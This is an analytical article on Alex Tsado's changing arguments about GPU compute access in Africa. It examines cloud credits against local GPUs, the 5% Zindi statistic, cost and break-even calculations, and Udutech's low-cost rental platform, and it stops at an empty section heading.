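# Alex Tsado on compute access as a bottleneck for African AI

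## Tsado's early view: rent GPUs from the cloud (2016 to 2021)

Alex Tsado is a Nigerian-born engineer and entrepreneur who argues that a shortage of affordable compute holds back AI research and business in Africa. Compute is the processing power that developers need to train and run AI models. Tsado worked for Nvidia, the American company whose chips supply much of that power worldwide, and in 2019 founded the Alliance for Africa's Intelligence (Alliance4ai), a non-profit that promotes AI on the continent. In 2025 he launched Udutech, a company that supplies computing power in Africa. In 2020 he advised people who could not afford the chips to rent them over the internet, but he now wants the chips to be in Africa.

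### From Nvidia to Alliance4ai

Tsado grew up in Benin City, in southern Nigeria, and won a scholarship to study electrical engineering at Columbia University in New York. He also worked at Goldman Sachs and earned an MBA from the Kellogg School of Management, according to *Alexander Tsado*, a short Nvidia staff biography. Onyango's profile for the bird story agency, also titled *Alexander Tsado*, says he joined Nvidia in 2016 and was given the task of opening up the cloud market. Cloud companies own large data centres and rent out the computers inside them. Tsado recalled having to teach Amazon, Microsoft and Google about AI and convince them that Nvidia's chips mattered. *Alliance4ai wants to increase AI adoption levels in Africa*, a Techpoint Africa interview from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, also lists China's Tencent among his customers.

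Nvidia's title for Tsado was senior product marketing manager for cloud AI and high-performance computing, but later profiles make the job sound grander. The entry on him in the African Leadership Institute's *Mappable Search of Tutu Fellows* credits him with deploying the first Nvidia AI chips at the world's largest cloud providers, and TechCabal's *Nigeria’s next big export isn’t oil, it’s AI computing power* calls him a former Nvidia executive. Either way, his work at Nvidia helped many organisations rent machines that few could buy, and his first advice to African developers was to rent them through the cloud.

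Tsado founded Alliance4ai with friends while still at Nvidia. Techpoint Africa's *How I Work From Home* profiled him during the spring 2020 lockdown, when he was in Oakland, California, and held both jobs. One was entirely remote, with colleagues in ten countries.

### What a GPU does, and three ways to get one

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does many calculations at once. Engineers designed it to draw video-game images, which require a separate small calculation for every dot on the screen. Training an AI model is similar work. The developer repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures its errors and adjusts the numbers inside it. Each round involves a vast number of multiplications that do not depend on one another, so a GPU can do thousands of them at once, while an ordinary processor does a few.

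Speed matters because developers rarely get a model right the first time. They change the data or a setting, train again and compare the results. A developer can test eight versions in a working day if each training run takes an hour, but needs more than two weeks if each run takes two days. Lelapa AI, which builds speech and language models for African languages, says poor access to compute results in models "built slowly, iterated less".

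A developer can own GPUs, rent them or receive credits for renting them. Tsado and Lee (2024) explain in *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power* that an owner with GPUs on site ("on-premise") pays the full price at the start and can then train as much as needed for the cost of the electricity. The starting price is the obstacle. In *Bridging the new digital divide*, the mobile operators' trade association GSMA puts the price of a GPU at 75% of GDP per person in Kenya and 69% in Senegal. Those percentages must refer to a modest card, because the same article gives prices of up to $40,000 for Nvidia's most powerful chips. In countries such as Ethiopia, import taxes raise the price further.

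Renters pay by the GPU-hour, which is the use of one GPU for one hour. The rental company Runpod has listed an A100, an Nvidia chip for data centres, at $1.59 an hour and a smaller workstation card at $0.27. Cloud credits are rental allowances that developers buy in advance or get from a cloud company or donor. Developers spend them on the cloud company's machines and pay the normal rate once the credits run out.

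Whether renting or owning is cheaper depends largely on utilization, the share of available hours in which a GPU does useful work. Suppose a machine costs $500,000 and lasts five years, or 43,800 hours. If it runs constantly, the purchase price works out to about $11 per hour of work, before electricity and staff. If it works a tenth of the time, that rises to about $114. Renters don't pay for idle hours, so renting suits a small team that trains a model occasionally, while owning suits a group large enough to keep the machine busy.

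### The advice of 2020

In an interview with Tsado, the Nigerian technology news site Techpoint Africa noted that high prices had kept fast GPUs from spreading. Tsado responded that anyone who could not afford $500,000 for a high-performance computer could rent one in the cloud "for as low as $10". The interview is undated but most likely dates from March or April 2020, because Tsado was still at Nvidia and the writer, Emmanuel Paul, closes by asking readers to follow COVID-19 advice from Nigeria's disease control agency.

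He did not say how much time the $10 bought. If he meant $10 an hour, the usual way of pricing such machines, then $500,000 would pay for 50,000 hours, or nearly six years of continuous use. A cloud company charging that rate would have to rent the machine out continuously for just as long to recover the purchase price, even before paying for electricity, so the $10 more probably bought an hour on part of such a machine. The comparison still holds for a beginner, who could try powerful hardware for $10. It holds less well for a team that trains models every day, which would spend $20,000 a year at that rate if it worked eight hours a day for 250 days.

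Tsado proposed covering that bill with cloud credits. Some accelerators (programmes that support young companies) were giving access to as much as $50,000 in credits, which he thought was enough to get a start-up going. At $10 an hour, that pays for 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of the working pattern above.

Even with machines for rent and credits on offer, Africa lagged far behind. Tsado blamed poor infrastructure, low purchasing power and "most importantly, a general lack of awareness". The wording is Paul's paraphrase, but it fits Tsado's complaint elsewhere in the interview that information about the accelerator programmes, and about what people had built with their help, was scarce in Africa. He said rich countries had billions of dollars to invest, while Africa had brainpower. Alliance4ai's work followed from this diagnosis. It ran "AI clinics" that put start-ups in touch with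 specialists abroad, wrote a self-study curriculum, and helped students form clubs of 5 to 40 members. It had chapters in Ghana, Rwanda and Tunisia.

Knowing about a service does not make it affordable or easy to use, which is the weak point in the argument. Low purchasing power was on Tsado's own list, and hourly billing does not solve it. Users have since reported other problems that he did not raise in 2020. Nigerian teams renting from foreign clouds have faced queues of several weeks, prices in US dollars and rules about where they may store data, according to AfricaNewsAnalysis' *How a former Nvidia employee is ensuring Africa has access to AI* (2026). Lelapa AI describes African start-ups working while Silicon Valley sleeps to get time on overseas servers. Tsado came to see credits as the second-best remedy.

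His view that the lag had several causes has held up better. The Science for Africa Foundation (2026) surveyed research institutions in March and April 2026 and kept 67 responses after a quality check. It scored their readiness for scientific computing at 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 3, or about 40%, and concluded that scarce hardware was only part of the problem. It also listed weaknesses in connectivity, energy, procurement, funding and skills. It did not list lack of awareness, Tsado's leading cause in 2020, but one would least expect to find that at universities that already do some scientific computing.

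Tsado gave some thought to hardware in Africa in 2020. That spring he and Nick Bradshaw, a co-founder of the trade show AI Expo Africa, were preparing an African programme for a United Nations summit on AI. In an article in ITU News Magazine's *AI for Good* (2020), published by the UN's telecommunications agency, they promised talks on data centre and supercomputer projects under way in Africa, among other topics such as malaria research and the preservation of African languages. They wrote that Africa would have 46% of the world's young people by 2030 and was spending $100 billion a year too little on infrastructure. Their main argument was that AI could help Africa work around missing infrastructure and manage with less, for example by directing a limited stock of fertilizer to the farmers who needed it. They did not discuss how much infrastructure AI itself requires.

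The same division of labour appears in an online session of the summit, which the South African Government's *Minister Ndabeni-Abrahams to deliver a keynote address* (2020) announced for 18 June. ITU's *Africa is at the AI innovation table* reports that Tsado said Africa was ready for the next wave of technology but had to create an enabling environment for it. The call for investment in data centres and cloud storage came from South Africa's communications minister, Stella Ndabeni-Abrahams.

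### Harm from AI built without Africans

A year later, in Built in Africa's interview *How Alliance4AI is Using AI to Bring Prosperity to Africans Worldwide* (17 May 2021), Tsado explained more fully why African participation mattered to him. He recalled being the only African on his team at Nvidia and said Black and brown people made up less than one percent of the industry. He said AI was increasingly being fitted to the people who built it, and that without input from others it would become harmful and "genocidal to black and brown people". He founded Alliance4ai to prevent this.

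In *Steps to building ethical and practical AI tools*, a separate talk for the Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural institute, Tsado explained how the harm would come about. A model learns from records of past decisions. If police and courts have jailed Black people disproportionately, and a developer trains a model on prison records without correcting for it, the model's recommendations will repeat the disparity. Tsado called this automating the past, and pointed to similar failures in hiring and health care. His remedy was for the people at risk to join the industry: "If you don't want bias in AI, you have to join AI."

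These examples support a charge of discrimination, which is much narrower than genocide. They also don't show how much a developer's origin would help, since an African engineer who trained a model on the same prison records would get the same result. Tsado seems to have recognised this, because when he described how his education company, Ahura AI, guards against such errors, he listed subject specialists and extensive testing on different populations as well as a diverse team.

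He also made an economic argument. In the 2021 interview, he guessed that Americans made more than half of the things they used and Africans less than one percent, and he wanted Africa to reach five percent. He told Built in Africa that goods would become cheaper and African countries would gain respect. He gave no source for these rough figures, which are unrelated to the five percent in the title of his 2024 article with Celina Lee, a figure for access to compute. He also thought that Africa's unmet needs could produce inventions useful elsewhere, as they had with M-Pesa, Kenya's mobile banking service. One of his examples was WeFarm, a Kenyan start-up whose AI service reached two million farmers by text message, without an internet connection.

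Alliance4ai's plan for getting there focused on government, education and start-ups. Tsado said that the organisation had identified more than seven "levers" that bring a technology industry to life and had chosen the three it thought most important. It advised governments on AI policy, gave schools and universities curricula and student clubs, and listed African AI companies so that investors could find them. If these three went well, others could take on the rest. Hardware was not among the three, though it may have been among the other levers, which Tsado did not name.

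Money probably influenced the choice. Alliance4ai ran on small sums from friends and family and could not have afforded even one $500,000 computer. Giving advice cost less, and there was demand for it. Smart Africa's *AI For Africa Blueprint* (2021), a policy guide, thanks Alliance4ai as a contributor alongside the World Bank, Microsoft and others, and Tsado later counted five African governments that his organisation had advised. He also had an example of talent succeeding with little equipment in InstaDeep, an AI research company from Tunisia that began with two people and two laptops and grew into an elite partner of Nvidia.

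One passage of the 2021 interview does point towards his later position. Tsado said that Western advisers tell founders to do only one thing, but that this works only where others have already built the infrastructure. In emerging markets, he said, a company has to supply the missing parts itself, as the noodle maker Indomie had done in Africa. He was explaining why Alliance4ai worked in three areas at once, but the same argument would apply equally well to installing GPUs.

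### A gap in 2022 and 2023

TechCabal later wrote that Tsado and his organisations had spent six years quietly laying the foundations of Nigeria's computing ambitions. The 2020 and 2021 interviews show a different kind of groundwork, in policy, training and publicity.

Tsado's emphasis had not clearly changed by the time of his Goethe-Institut talk. The talk dates from about May 2023, since he mentions that a global AI conference had met in Africa for the first time the week before. He explained what GPUs were and why they had to be fast. But when he listed what Africa was short of, he named roads, teachers, doctors and internet connections, and he presented AI as a way to do more with few of them.

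By November 2024 Tsado's order of priorities had changed. In an article for the UN Development Programme, he and Lee warned that without compute a great digital divide would open up, however much regulation and talent Africa had. Lee runs Zindi, a data science competition platform with members across Africa, and they based the warning on an analysis of its users that they described as earlier work. Tsado had therefore probably changed his emphasis some time before the article appeared. No known statement of his from 2022 or 2023 explains when or why. The worldwide rush for GPUs after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is an obvious possible reason, but that is a guess based on the timing.

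## The 2024 case: the five percent figure, and local GPUs against cloud credits

Tsado and Lee published their article on 12 November 2024 as a guest post on UNDP's website. That week, UNDP, Italy (then president of the G7) and a group of African business leaders met in San Francisco to seek partnerships with technology companies. The article was partly a pitch, as the two wanted the AI Hub for Sustainable Development, a new programme led by Italy and UNDP, to help finance GPUs in Africa. They opened with a statistic about how few people there could use one.

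### Who the five percent are

Tsado and Lee wrote that they analysed compute use among 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, Lee's competition platform. One percent, or about 110 people, had GPUs in their own offices. Another 4%, about 440 people, paid for GPUs in the cloud, usually with cloud credits or investors' money. Most of this second group could afford about $1,000 a month, which Tsado and Lee estimated would buy two hours a day on an Nvidia A100, a GPU they already called old. The remaining 95% worked on laptops without GPUs or used Google Colab, a free service that gives limited time on Google's machines.

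Tsado and Lee did not explain how they chose the 11,000, when they collected the data, or whether it came from usage records or self-reports. Zindi had more than 80,000 registered members worldwide by May 2025, according to a company notice in Techzim (2025), which describes them as practitioners "of all levels". ITWeb, a South African technology site, says the members include data analysts and product managers as well as AI specialists, and that many were looking for work. Many members also join to learn. Qubit Hub's *Insights from the Africa AI Village at UNGA 80* (2025) summarises a Zindi study of more than 8,000 Kenyan users, in which nearly one in five had changed careers after joining.

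A product manager, or a student on a first course, may need only a laptop and Colab. Tsado and Lee did not report how many of the 95% wanted to train something larger and could not, so their figure does not measure a shortage. Their headline, that only 5% have the compute they need, also overstates access in one respect, because they count people with two hours a day as having enough, although the article describes them as constrained. The analysis is decent evidence that GPUs are rare among Zindi's users, but weak evidence about the needs of African AI developers as a whole.

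*Mapping Scientific Computing to Power Research, Big Data, and AI in Africa* (Korir, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method used in the Science for Africa Foundation's survey. GPUs and other AI chips were among the weakest areas, along with ordinary processors and software. The data are self-reported and count institutions rather than people, so they support the claim of scarcity but don't confirm the five percent figure.

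Tsado and Lee also wrote that a start-up in a G7 country can revise its model every 30 minutes during training, while an African competitor may wait up to six days. They gave no source for either number. A 288-fold gap is possible. A job that needs 12 hours on one A100 takes six days for a team that can afford two hours a day, and half an hour for a team that can spread it perfectly across 24 A100s. But that gap comes from the teams' budgets, and a start-up in Milan that could afford only two hours a day would also wait six days.

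### How the figure spread

Brookings, a Washington think tank, stayed closest to the original in February 2025. It gave all three shares and identified the group as Zindi's data scientists, though it called the analysis a "study". ITWeb Brainstorm called it a survey and gave 11,000 as the size of Zindi's whole network. Lewis's April 2025 article for CNN, *Africa's first 'AI factory' could be a breakthrough for the continent*, credited the figure to Zindi, "a community of 80,000 AI builders", but left out the 11,000, so a reader would assume the analysis had covered the whole community. Equity Axis reported that 5% had "sufficient" computing power, a judgement about need that the data cannot support.

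In June 2025 Marcos Neto, who heads UNDP's policy bureau, said in a speech launching the AI Hub in Rome that only 5% of African AI innovators had the compute they needed. Neto (2025), in *Time for Africa to lead the global AI revolution*, named no source. Qubit Hub, a Kenyan compute project, then credited the figure to UNDP while linking to the guest post, although two advocates had drawn it from one company's users.

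Villpress wrongly wrote in 2026 that one percent of the five percent had GPUs on site, which would be five or six people out of 11,000. The correct share is one-fifth, or 110 people, as Qubit Hub wrote. Villpress also repeated the comparison of six days with 30 minutes, calling it a "physical infrastructure gap". Consultancy.africa's *Infrastructure and investment gap a major hurdle to Africa's AI revolution* gives the five percent figure as the position "at present". None of these accounts reports a new count.

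Brookings used the figure to make a point about AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing harm. Some researchers hope that Africans can contribute through open-access AI, models that developers let outsiders use or download. Outsiders can test these models for dangerous behaviour or retrain them to behave better. Brookings objected that this work requires GPUs and cloud services that few African researchers can get, and that blackouts and patchy internet make it even harder. It suggested that African researchers share computing resources.

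The objection is strongest for retraining. Brookings also proposed that Africans test how models behave in languages other than English. A researcher can do that over the internet without a GPU if the developer allows it, and more GPUs would not secure that permission. One African safety researcher told Brookings that requests for access to models were met with scepticism.

### What "75% of GDP per person" means

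GSMA's figure for the price of a GPU in Kenya, 75% of GDP per person, comes from AI4D, a programme that supports AI research in Africa. GSMA's *AI for Africa* (2024) puts the price at 22% of GDP per person in South Africa. It concludes that a GPU is 31 times more expensive in Kenya, and 9 times more expensive in South Africa, than in high-income countries.

These multiples measure price relative to income, so they do not mean that Kenyans pay more dollars. AI4D's *AI in Africa* (2024) found that the absolute cost of compute is similar across regions and is high in Africa only relative to income. If a GPU costs the same in Kenya and Germany, its price as a share of GDP per person is about 31 times higher in Kenya because German GDP per person is about 31 times higher. The same would be true of a bicycle or any other product sold at one world price.

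Kenya's GDP per person is roughly $2,000, so the GPU in the comparison cost about $1,500. But Lewis placed the statistic just after the $40,000 price of Nvidia's most powerful chips, and Brookings wrote that it referred to an A100, which costs far more than $1,500 to buy. Renting an A100 for a month at $2 an hour would cost about $1,460, so AI4D may have meant rent, but the price of a mid-range card would fit just as well. A $40,000 chip costs almost 20 times the average African household's yearly income, according to Africa Is Country's *Africa and the AI race* (2025). Tsado blurred the same distinction in a December 2025 article for the World Economic Forum, where he and a co-author wrote that one high-end GPU rivals an average citizen's annual income in some markets.

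The income comparison is useful for a student who wants to buy a card, but less so for a company, which pays for GPUs out of sales or investment and cares more about the dollar price. That price can also be higher in Africa. According to The Guardian Nigeria's *Priced out of the future*, cloud compute can cost 25 to 40% more in Nigeria, Kenya and Ghana than in Europe or North America. Sarah Rees, whose company Signwl tracks GPU prices, told allAfrica that renting an H100, the A100's successor, cost about $13.55 an hour in Africa in May 2026, against a global average of $7.32. A developer can avoid the higher price by renting a machine overseas, unless data residency rules require the data to stay in the country.

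### Credits or local GPUs

Tsado and Lee described two ways for a donor to help. The donor can buy or solicit a large pool of cloud credits from American companies and hand them out, or buy tens or hundreds of GPUs, install them in African countries and let people across the continent use them free or at a subsidised rate. They acknowledged that credits are quicker to arrange, easier to find co-sponsors for and less risky for a first-time donor. The AI Hub's planners had leaned towards the cloud. UNDP's *AI Hub for Sustainable Development*, a 2024 report on the Hub's design, calls the cloud an effective alternative because on-premise equipment requires so much capital and training.

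Tsado and Lee say the first problem with cloud credits is that African researchers rarely get the newer GPUs and have to wait until users in the United States, or wherever the machines are, have stopped work. Lelapa AI has described the same experience, and Futurism's *Artificial Inequality* cites a New York Times report that engineers at Qhala, a Kenyan start-up building a language model, have to plan their work around such waits. A better contract could fix some of this. *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* shows that AWS, Amazon's cloud company, rents out GPU servers in blocks of time that customers book ahead, which a donor could buy.

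Tsado and Lee also complained that earlier American programmes had failed to pick recipients who would use their credits. Local GPUs do not remove that problem, because someone still has to allocate the hours. At a May 2026 workshop about a shared cluster at the University of Cape Town, the statistics lecturer Georgina Rakotonirainy pointed out that equal shares, equal waiting times and equal access for every institution are all fair but can conflict (Thwani, 2026, *African Compute Initiative's inception workshop advances shared vision for AI infrastructure*).

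Credits that reach leading researchers run out within months. The $50,000 package that Tsado recommended to start-ups in 2020 would last ten months at the $5,000 a month that he and Lee assumed in 2024. A GPU on site keeps working as long as someone pays for electricity and repairs.

Finally, people in Africa don't learn to install and run a cluster by using cloud credits, and using credits doesn't test new ways of powering one. Tsado and Lee thought that success at both would encourage private investors. Korir and colleagues found that many institutions lack people who can manage GPU clusters. This supports the case for training, but it also means that donated machines could sit idle until people are trained.

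Tsado and Lee acknowledged that local GPUs carry significant risks, which had deterred donors, and said Alliance4ai had worked to reduce them. One is unreliable power grids, which Tsado told CNN had put people off building large GPU facilities in Africa. Korir and colleagues add import restrictions, administrative delays and poor network connections inside universities, which can keep researchers from reaching a shared machine elsewhere. Delays matter because GPUs age fast. Rob Simmonds, who helps run the ilifu research cloud, told the Cape Town workshop that a cluster loses most value "in the first 18 months" and that getting it running quickly and reliably matters more than maximum performance.

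At least one group of donors has since accepted these risks. AI4D is using British and Canadian government money to back the Cape Town cluster, according to the University of Cape Town's *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative* (2026).

### The $1 million comparison

Tsado and Lee supported their preference with a sum. They wrote that $1 million in credits would support ten start-ups for two years, with each spending roughly $5,000 a month to use an A100 for five hours a day. The same money spent on local GPUs would support 50% more start-ups, with double the daily use, for five years or more. In hours of machine time:

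- Credits: 10 start-ups × 5 hours × 365 days × 2 years = 36,500 hours
- Local GPUs: 15 start-ups × 10 hours × 365 days × 5 years = 273,750 hours

In this comparison, local GPUs are 7.5 times better than cloud credits. One machine running constantly provides 43,800 hours in five years, so the plan needs 6.25 such machines. If the whole budget goes on buying them, that allows $160,000 for each.

The cloud credits calculation does not quite add up. Ten start-ups spending $5,000 a month for 24 months would need $1.2 million. Five hours a day is about 152 hours a month, so $5,000 a month works out to $33 an hour. That is far too much for one A100, but almost exactly what AWS charged for a server containing eight. Millman's *AWS launches next-gen GPU instances for machine learning* gives the launch price as $32.77 an hour. AWS's *Announcing up to 45% price reduction for Amazon EC2 NVIDIA GPU-accelerated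 instances* (2025) records a 33% cut from June 2025, and Holori's *AWS p4d.24xlarge Price* (2026) lists $21.96 in July 2026, which matches a 33% cut from $32.77. The launch price therefore still applied when Tsado and Lee wrote, and it works out to $4.10 an hour for each A100.

They probably treated the server as a single GPU because AWS does not rent out A100s singly (*AWS EC2 GPU rental pricing*, 2026). Their other price, $1,000 a month for two hours a day, is about $16 an hour, which matches neither the server's price nor a single GPU's.

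The slip matters if it affects only one side of the comparison. Ten start-ups with eight-GPU servers would get 292,000 GPU-hours from the credits, slightly more than the 273,750 that 6.25 single GPUs could provide in Africa. But $160,000 is far too much for one A100, so the local machines were presumably servers too, and the calculations below assume this.

Owners also pay for electricity, cooling and staff. TechCabal reports that operators spend 20 to 30% "of their cost annually" on these, which could mean a share of the purchase price each year or a share of the operator's total costs. A $160,000 server would cost $320,000 to $400,000 over five years on the first reading, and $200,000 to $229,000 on the second. Even on the first reading, $1 million would buy and run two and a half to three servers, which could supply at least 109,500 hours, three times what Tsado and Lee expected from credits.

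That still assumes the servers run day and night. A server used only during a 40-hour week is busy 24% of the time. Training jobs can run overnight, but power cuts, repairs and gaps between users reduce utilization. Renting is cheaper below the break-even utilization, which is the cost of owning a server divided by the cost of renting one for every hour of its life. For example, if owning a server costs $320,000 over 43,800 hours and renting one costs $32.77 an hour, the break-even utilization is 22%.

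| Cost of owning one eight-A100 server | Rent of $32.77 an hour (AWS, 2024) | Rent of $21.96 (AWS, July 2026) | Rent of $11.80 (AWS, booked ahead) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase only, 5 years: $160,000 | 11% | 17% | 31% |
| Running costs 20–30% of total costs, 5 years: $200,000–229,000 | 14–16% | 21–24% | 39–44% |
| Running costs 20–30% of purchase price a year, 5 years: $320,000–400,000 | 22–28% | 33–42% | 62–77% |
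| The same running costs, but the server is obsolete after 3 years: $256,000–304,000 | 30–35% | 44–53% | 83–98% |

At AWS's 2024 list price, Tsado and Lee were right by a wide margin that buying a server was cheaper than renting one. Even with the highest running costs, a server that lasted five years broke even with less than seven hours of use a day. But within seven months of that November, AWS cut the price of renting an equivalent server by a third. AWS charges $11.80 an hour for servers booked ahead. At that price, a purchased server needs 15 to 19 hours of use a day to break even over five years, and almost constant use if it is obsolete after three.

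Two facts make local GPUs more competitive than this result suggests. A buyer in late 2026 should pay less than $160,000 for such an old model, which lowers every percentage in the table. The cheap servers are also in the United States. Spheron (2026), a GPU rental company, found that none of the three biggest cloud companies had listed GPU machines in their South African regions by mid-2026. If A100s carry the 85% African premium that Rees found for H100s, the July 2026 price rises to about $41 an hour, and a local server with the heavier running costs breaks even at 18 to 22%. Local GPUs therefore make most financial sense for teams that have to keep their data in Africa.

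### The $15 million proposal

Tsado and Lee's ideal was a $15 million investment in GPU clusters in several African regions, which would serve around 100 start-ups or research teams for several years. They meant it as a demonstration and hoped the results would persuade private investors to follow. Consultancy.africa cites an estimate that closing the continent's compute gap would take $2.5 billion by the end of the decade.

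The proposal budgets $150,000 for each team, while the $1 million comparison budgeted about $67,000. At the lower rate, $15 million would have supported 225 teams. Tsado and Lee did not explain the difference, but running costs could account for it. Five years of running costs, at 25% of the purchase price a year, would raise the lower figure to exactly $150,000. The match may be a coincidence, but it makes the $15 million plan the more realistic budget.

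## From advocate to supplier: Udutech and small GPU systems in 2025

In March 2025, four months after Tsado and Lee proposed their $15 million demonstration, a private company announced a far larger plan. Tsado welcomed it, but he had just started his own company, which favoured many small systems over a few large ones.

### Cassava's plan and Tsado's response

Cassava Technologies, the digital infrastructure company of the Zimbabwean telecoms billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, planned to install Nvidia supercomputers in its South African data centres by June 2025, and then in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. The company's *Cassava to upgrade its data centres with NVIDIA supercomputers* (2025) describes such a site as an "AI factory", where African businesses, governments and researchers can train AI while their data stays on the continent. A year later, its *Cassava scales African AI Infrastructure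 with NVIDIA-Powered AI Factories* still listed the installations in the other four countries as planned.

Estimates of the project's size differ widely. Onyango puts it at $150 million for five supercomputers, while *Take the Train* (Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues, 2026) gives about $720 million and up to 12,000 GPUs. The second estimate is about $60,000 per GPU, which presumably covers buildings, power and networking as well as chips.

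Tsado told CNN that this was "the first big public commitment" and might move other people like Masiyiwa to make their own. He also argued that GPUs create some of their own demand. People have more reason to collect data once they can process it, he said, and more reason to train talent once there are machines to use. If he is right, a count of today's users understates the need, and a cluster that looks underused in its first year may fill up later, though the owner has to pay for the idle hours until then.

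His main doubt, Lewis reports, was how Cassava would cope with unreliable power grids. Lee instead raised the problem that many people who might use the finished AI services have only basic smartphones and limited internet access.

### Small systems linked by software

Udutech's alternative is a GPU system that costs less than $150,000 and draws less than one megawatt. Tsado told Onyango that Cassava was copying the American strategy of building a few huge supercomputers, whereas his systems could fit in a village. Banks, telecom operators and philanthropies would buy one or more, and Udutech's software would link the systems so developers could use machines elsewhere. He also offers the software to owners of large clusters, so Cassava could be a customer as well as a rival.

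The low price widens the range of buyers. A bank could pay for one system out of an ordinary technology budget, use it to check transactions for fraud, and rent out the spare hours. The $150 million that Onyango attributes to Cassava's plan could buy 1,000 such systems, each in a different place.

A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so the one-megawatt limit would allow nearly 100 of them, far more than $150,000 would buy. But even 10 kilowatts is a lot for a village. Running day and night at full load, one server would use 240 kilowatt-hours a day. With five hours of full sun a day, that would take about 48 kilowatts of solar panels, plus batteries and cooling.

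Small systems therefore need much less electricity than an AI factory, but the supply still has to be steady. Manouan and colleagues cite survey findings that fewer than half of Africans have reliable grid electricity. A large site can address this by locating next to a power station. In Uganda, for example, Synectics Technologies and Schneider Electric plan a 100-megawatt computing centre within the Karuma hydropower station. Small systems scattered across many places would each need their own source of steady power.

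Linking the systems has limits too. Developers train the largest models on thousands of GPUs in one place, because the chips must constantly exchange results, and ordinary internet connections are too slow for that. Software can send a small job to whichever machine is free, but it can't turn distant machines into one supercomputer. A network of African machines also doesn't automatically satisfy data residency rules. If Nigerian law requires a hospital to keep its records in Nigeria, the hospital can't process them on an idle GPU in Kenya.

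Tsado accepts the limit on size. "The African AI we're building is about access, not super intelligence," he told Onyango. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability, and the companies pursuing it spend far more than a small system costs. Manouan and colleagues estimate that renting the 16,000 GPUs used to train Llama 3 405B, a large model from Meta, would have cost more than $60 million. They recommend that African developers adapt existing open models to local languages, as Sunbird AI has done in Uganda.

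Many useful jobs are smaller still. At Strathmore University in Nairobi, a researcher's model for predicting causes of death took more than a week on a laptop and sometimes failed to finish. The university's *Building Africa's AI future one GPU at a time* says that the model takes hours on GPUs from Udutech. A laptop is a weak baseline, and a GPU overseas might have done as well, but the example shows how much one researcher can gain from modest equipment.

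Tsado's own example is less convincing. He described a sick old woman who now travels ten hours to see a doctor. With a GPU box nearby, he said, a local pharmacist could use a phone to look up the information needed to help her. But a phone with an internet connection can reach a model running anywhere, so the nearby box helps only where outside connections are poor, and it would be hard to power and repair there.

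### The Africa GPU Hub

Udutech's rental platform, the Africa GPU Hub, opened in mid-2025. Onyango says it was active by June, while TechCabal dates the launch to August. Both could be right if a public launch followed a quieter start. The platform is based in Lagos, and customers rent its GPUs remotely at an advertised price of less than $1 an hour.

Onyango calls it the first live indigenous platform to offer Africans access to GPUs. That is doubtful for the continent as a whole, because ITWeb Africa's *ST Digital launches AI hosting solution in Cameroon, Cote d'Ivoire* (2025) reported a similar service from ST Digital, a pan-African company, in February. Manouan and colleagues report that ST Digital also accepts mobile money, and that credit card ownership in sub-Saharan Africa averaged only 4.2% in 2021. Foreign cloud companies usually ask for a card, so a local seller that accepts mobile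 money can serve customers without one, wherever the GPUs are.

In 2024, Tsado and Lee put the price of two hours a day on an A100 at $1,000 a month. At $1 an hour, that amount would run one GPU day and night for a month, with more than $250 left over. But the GPUs may not be comparable, because neither Onyango nor TechCabal names the one customers get for $1, and prices depend heavily on the model.

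*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks posted prices at 75 providers. In November 2026 the median was $5.45 an hour for the newest GPUs, $1.60 for models from 2020 to 2023, which include the A100 and H100, and $1.06 for older ones. The market was cheaper when Udutech set its price, but Manouan and colleagues report that even then H100s typically cost more than $2.20 an hour on reserved contracts. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that H100 rents had risen 40% by spring 2026. A dollar an hour is therefore very cheap for an H100, cheap for an A100 and ordinary for a small card.

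### Can $1 an hour pay for the machine?

This estimate assumes that one of Udutech's $150,000 systems holds eight GPUs, as many AI servers do. Rented nonstop at $1 an hour each, the GPUs would earn about $70,000 a year. If annual running costs were 20 to 30% of the purchase price, or $30,000 to $45,000, the owner would recover that price in roughly four to six years. If the 20 to 30% refers instead to total costs over five years, payback would take about two and a half years.

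The table uses the higher running costs and varies the other assumptions.

| What the $150,000 system holds | Yearly rent | Left after running costs | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GPUs at $1 an hour, always rented | $70,000 | $25,000–40,000 | 4–6 years |
| 8 GPUs at $1, rented 60% of the time | $42,000 | –$3,000 to $12,000 | 12 years or never |
| 3 top GPUs at $1, always rented | $26,000 | A loss | Never |
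| 30 small GPUs at $0.52, always rented | $137,000 | $92,000–107,000 | About 1.5 years |

Even a payback period of four to six years is uncomfortably long, given Simmonds's warning at the Cape Town workshop that a cluster loses most value in its first 18 months. In that time, eight fully rented GPUs would earn back only 25 to 40% of their price, and customers would then expect a discount on the ageing chips.

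Cheaper chips could explain how Udutech charges so little. Nvidia's top GPUs cost up to $40,000 each, so $150,000 would buy three without a server, and a system with eight at that price must use lesser ones. Small cards can rent for well under a dollar an hour without any subsidy. Presland (2024) announced a price of $0.52 for one at the American cloud company Akamai. The 30 cards in the table are a guess at what the money would buy, but they show that a low price can be profitable if the chips are cheap enough and customers want them. But small cards have less memory, so they can't handle the larger models.

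Donations may also explain the low price. TechCabal reports that Alliance4ai has mobilised about $8 million worth of GPUs through philanthropic partnerships, for free or subsidised use by students and innovation hubs. That would pay for 53 systems at $150,000 each. The operator of a donated eight-GPU system has to recover only the running costs, which are 43 to 64 cents per GPU-hour if customers rent it constantly. TechCabal does not say whether paying customers also use the donated machines. If they do, the low price shows that donors can make GPUs affordable, but private investors might still not get their money back.

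Udutech may also be reselling other companies' capacity. TechCabal says the Hub connects servers in Lagos with clusters "across Africa and beyond". A reseller doesn't have to buy GPUs and can look for idle ones at a discount. That would help customers who only want a low price, but it is hard to reconcile with Tsado's premise that, in the words of TechCabal's *Alex Tsado*, "you cannot build a sovereign AI ecosystem on rented infrastructure". At least some of the capacity is local, since the AI BRIDGE project used GPUs in Nigeria.

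Cheaper chips are the simplest explanation, because other companies already rent them out at such prices. Udutech could be combining all three.

### Are GPUs like refineries?

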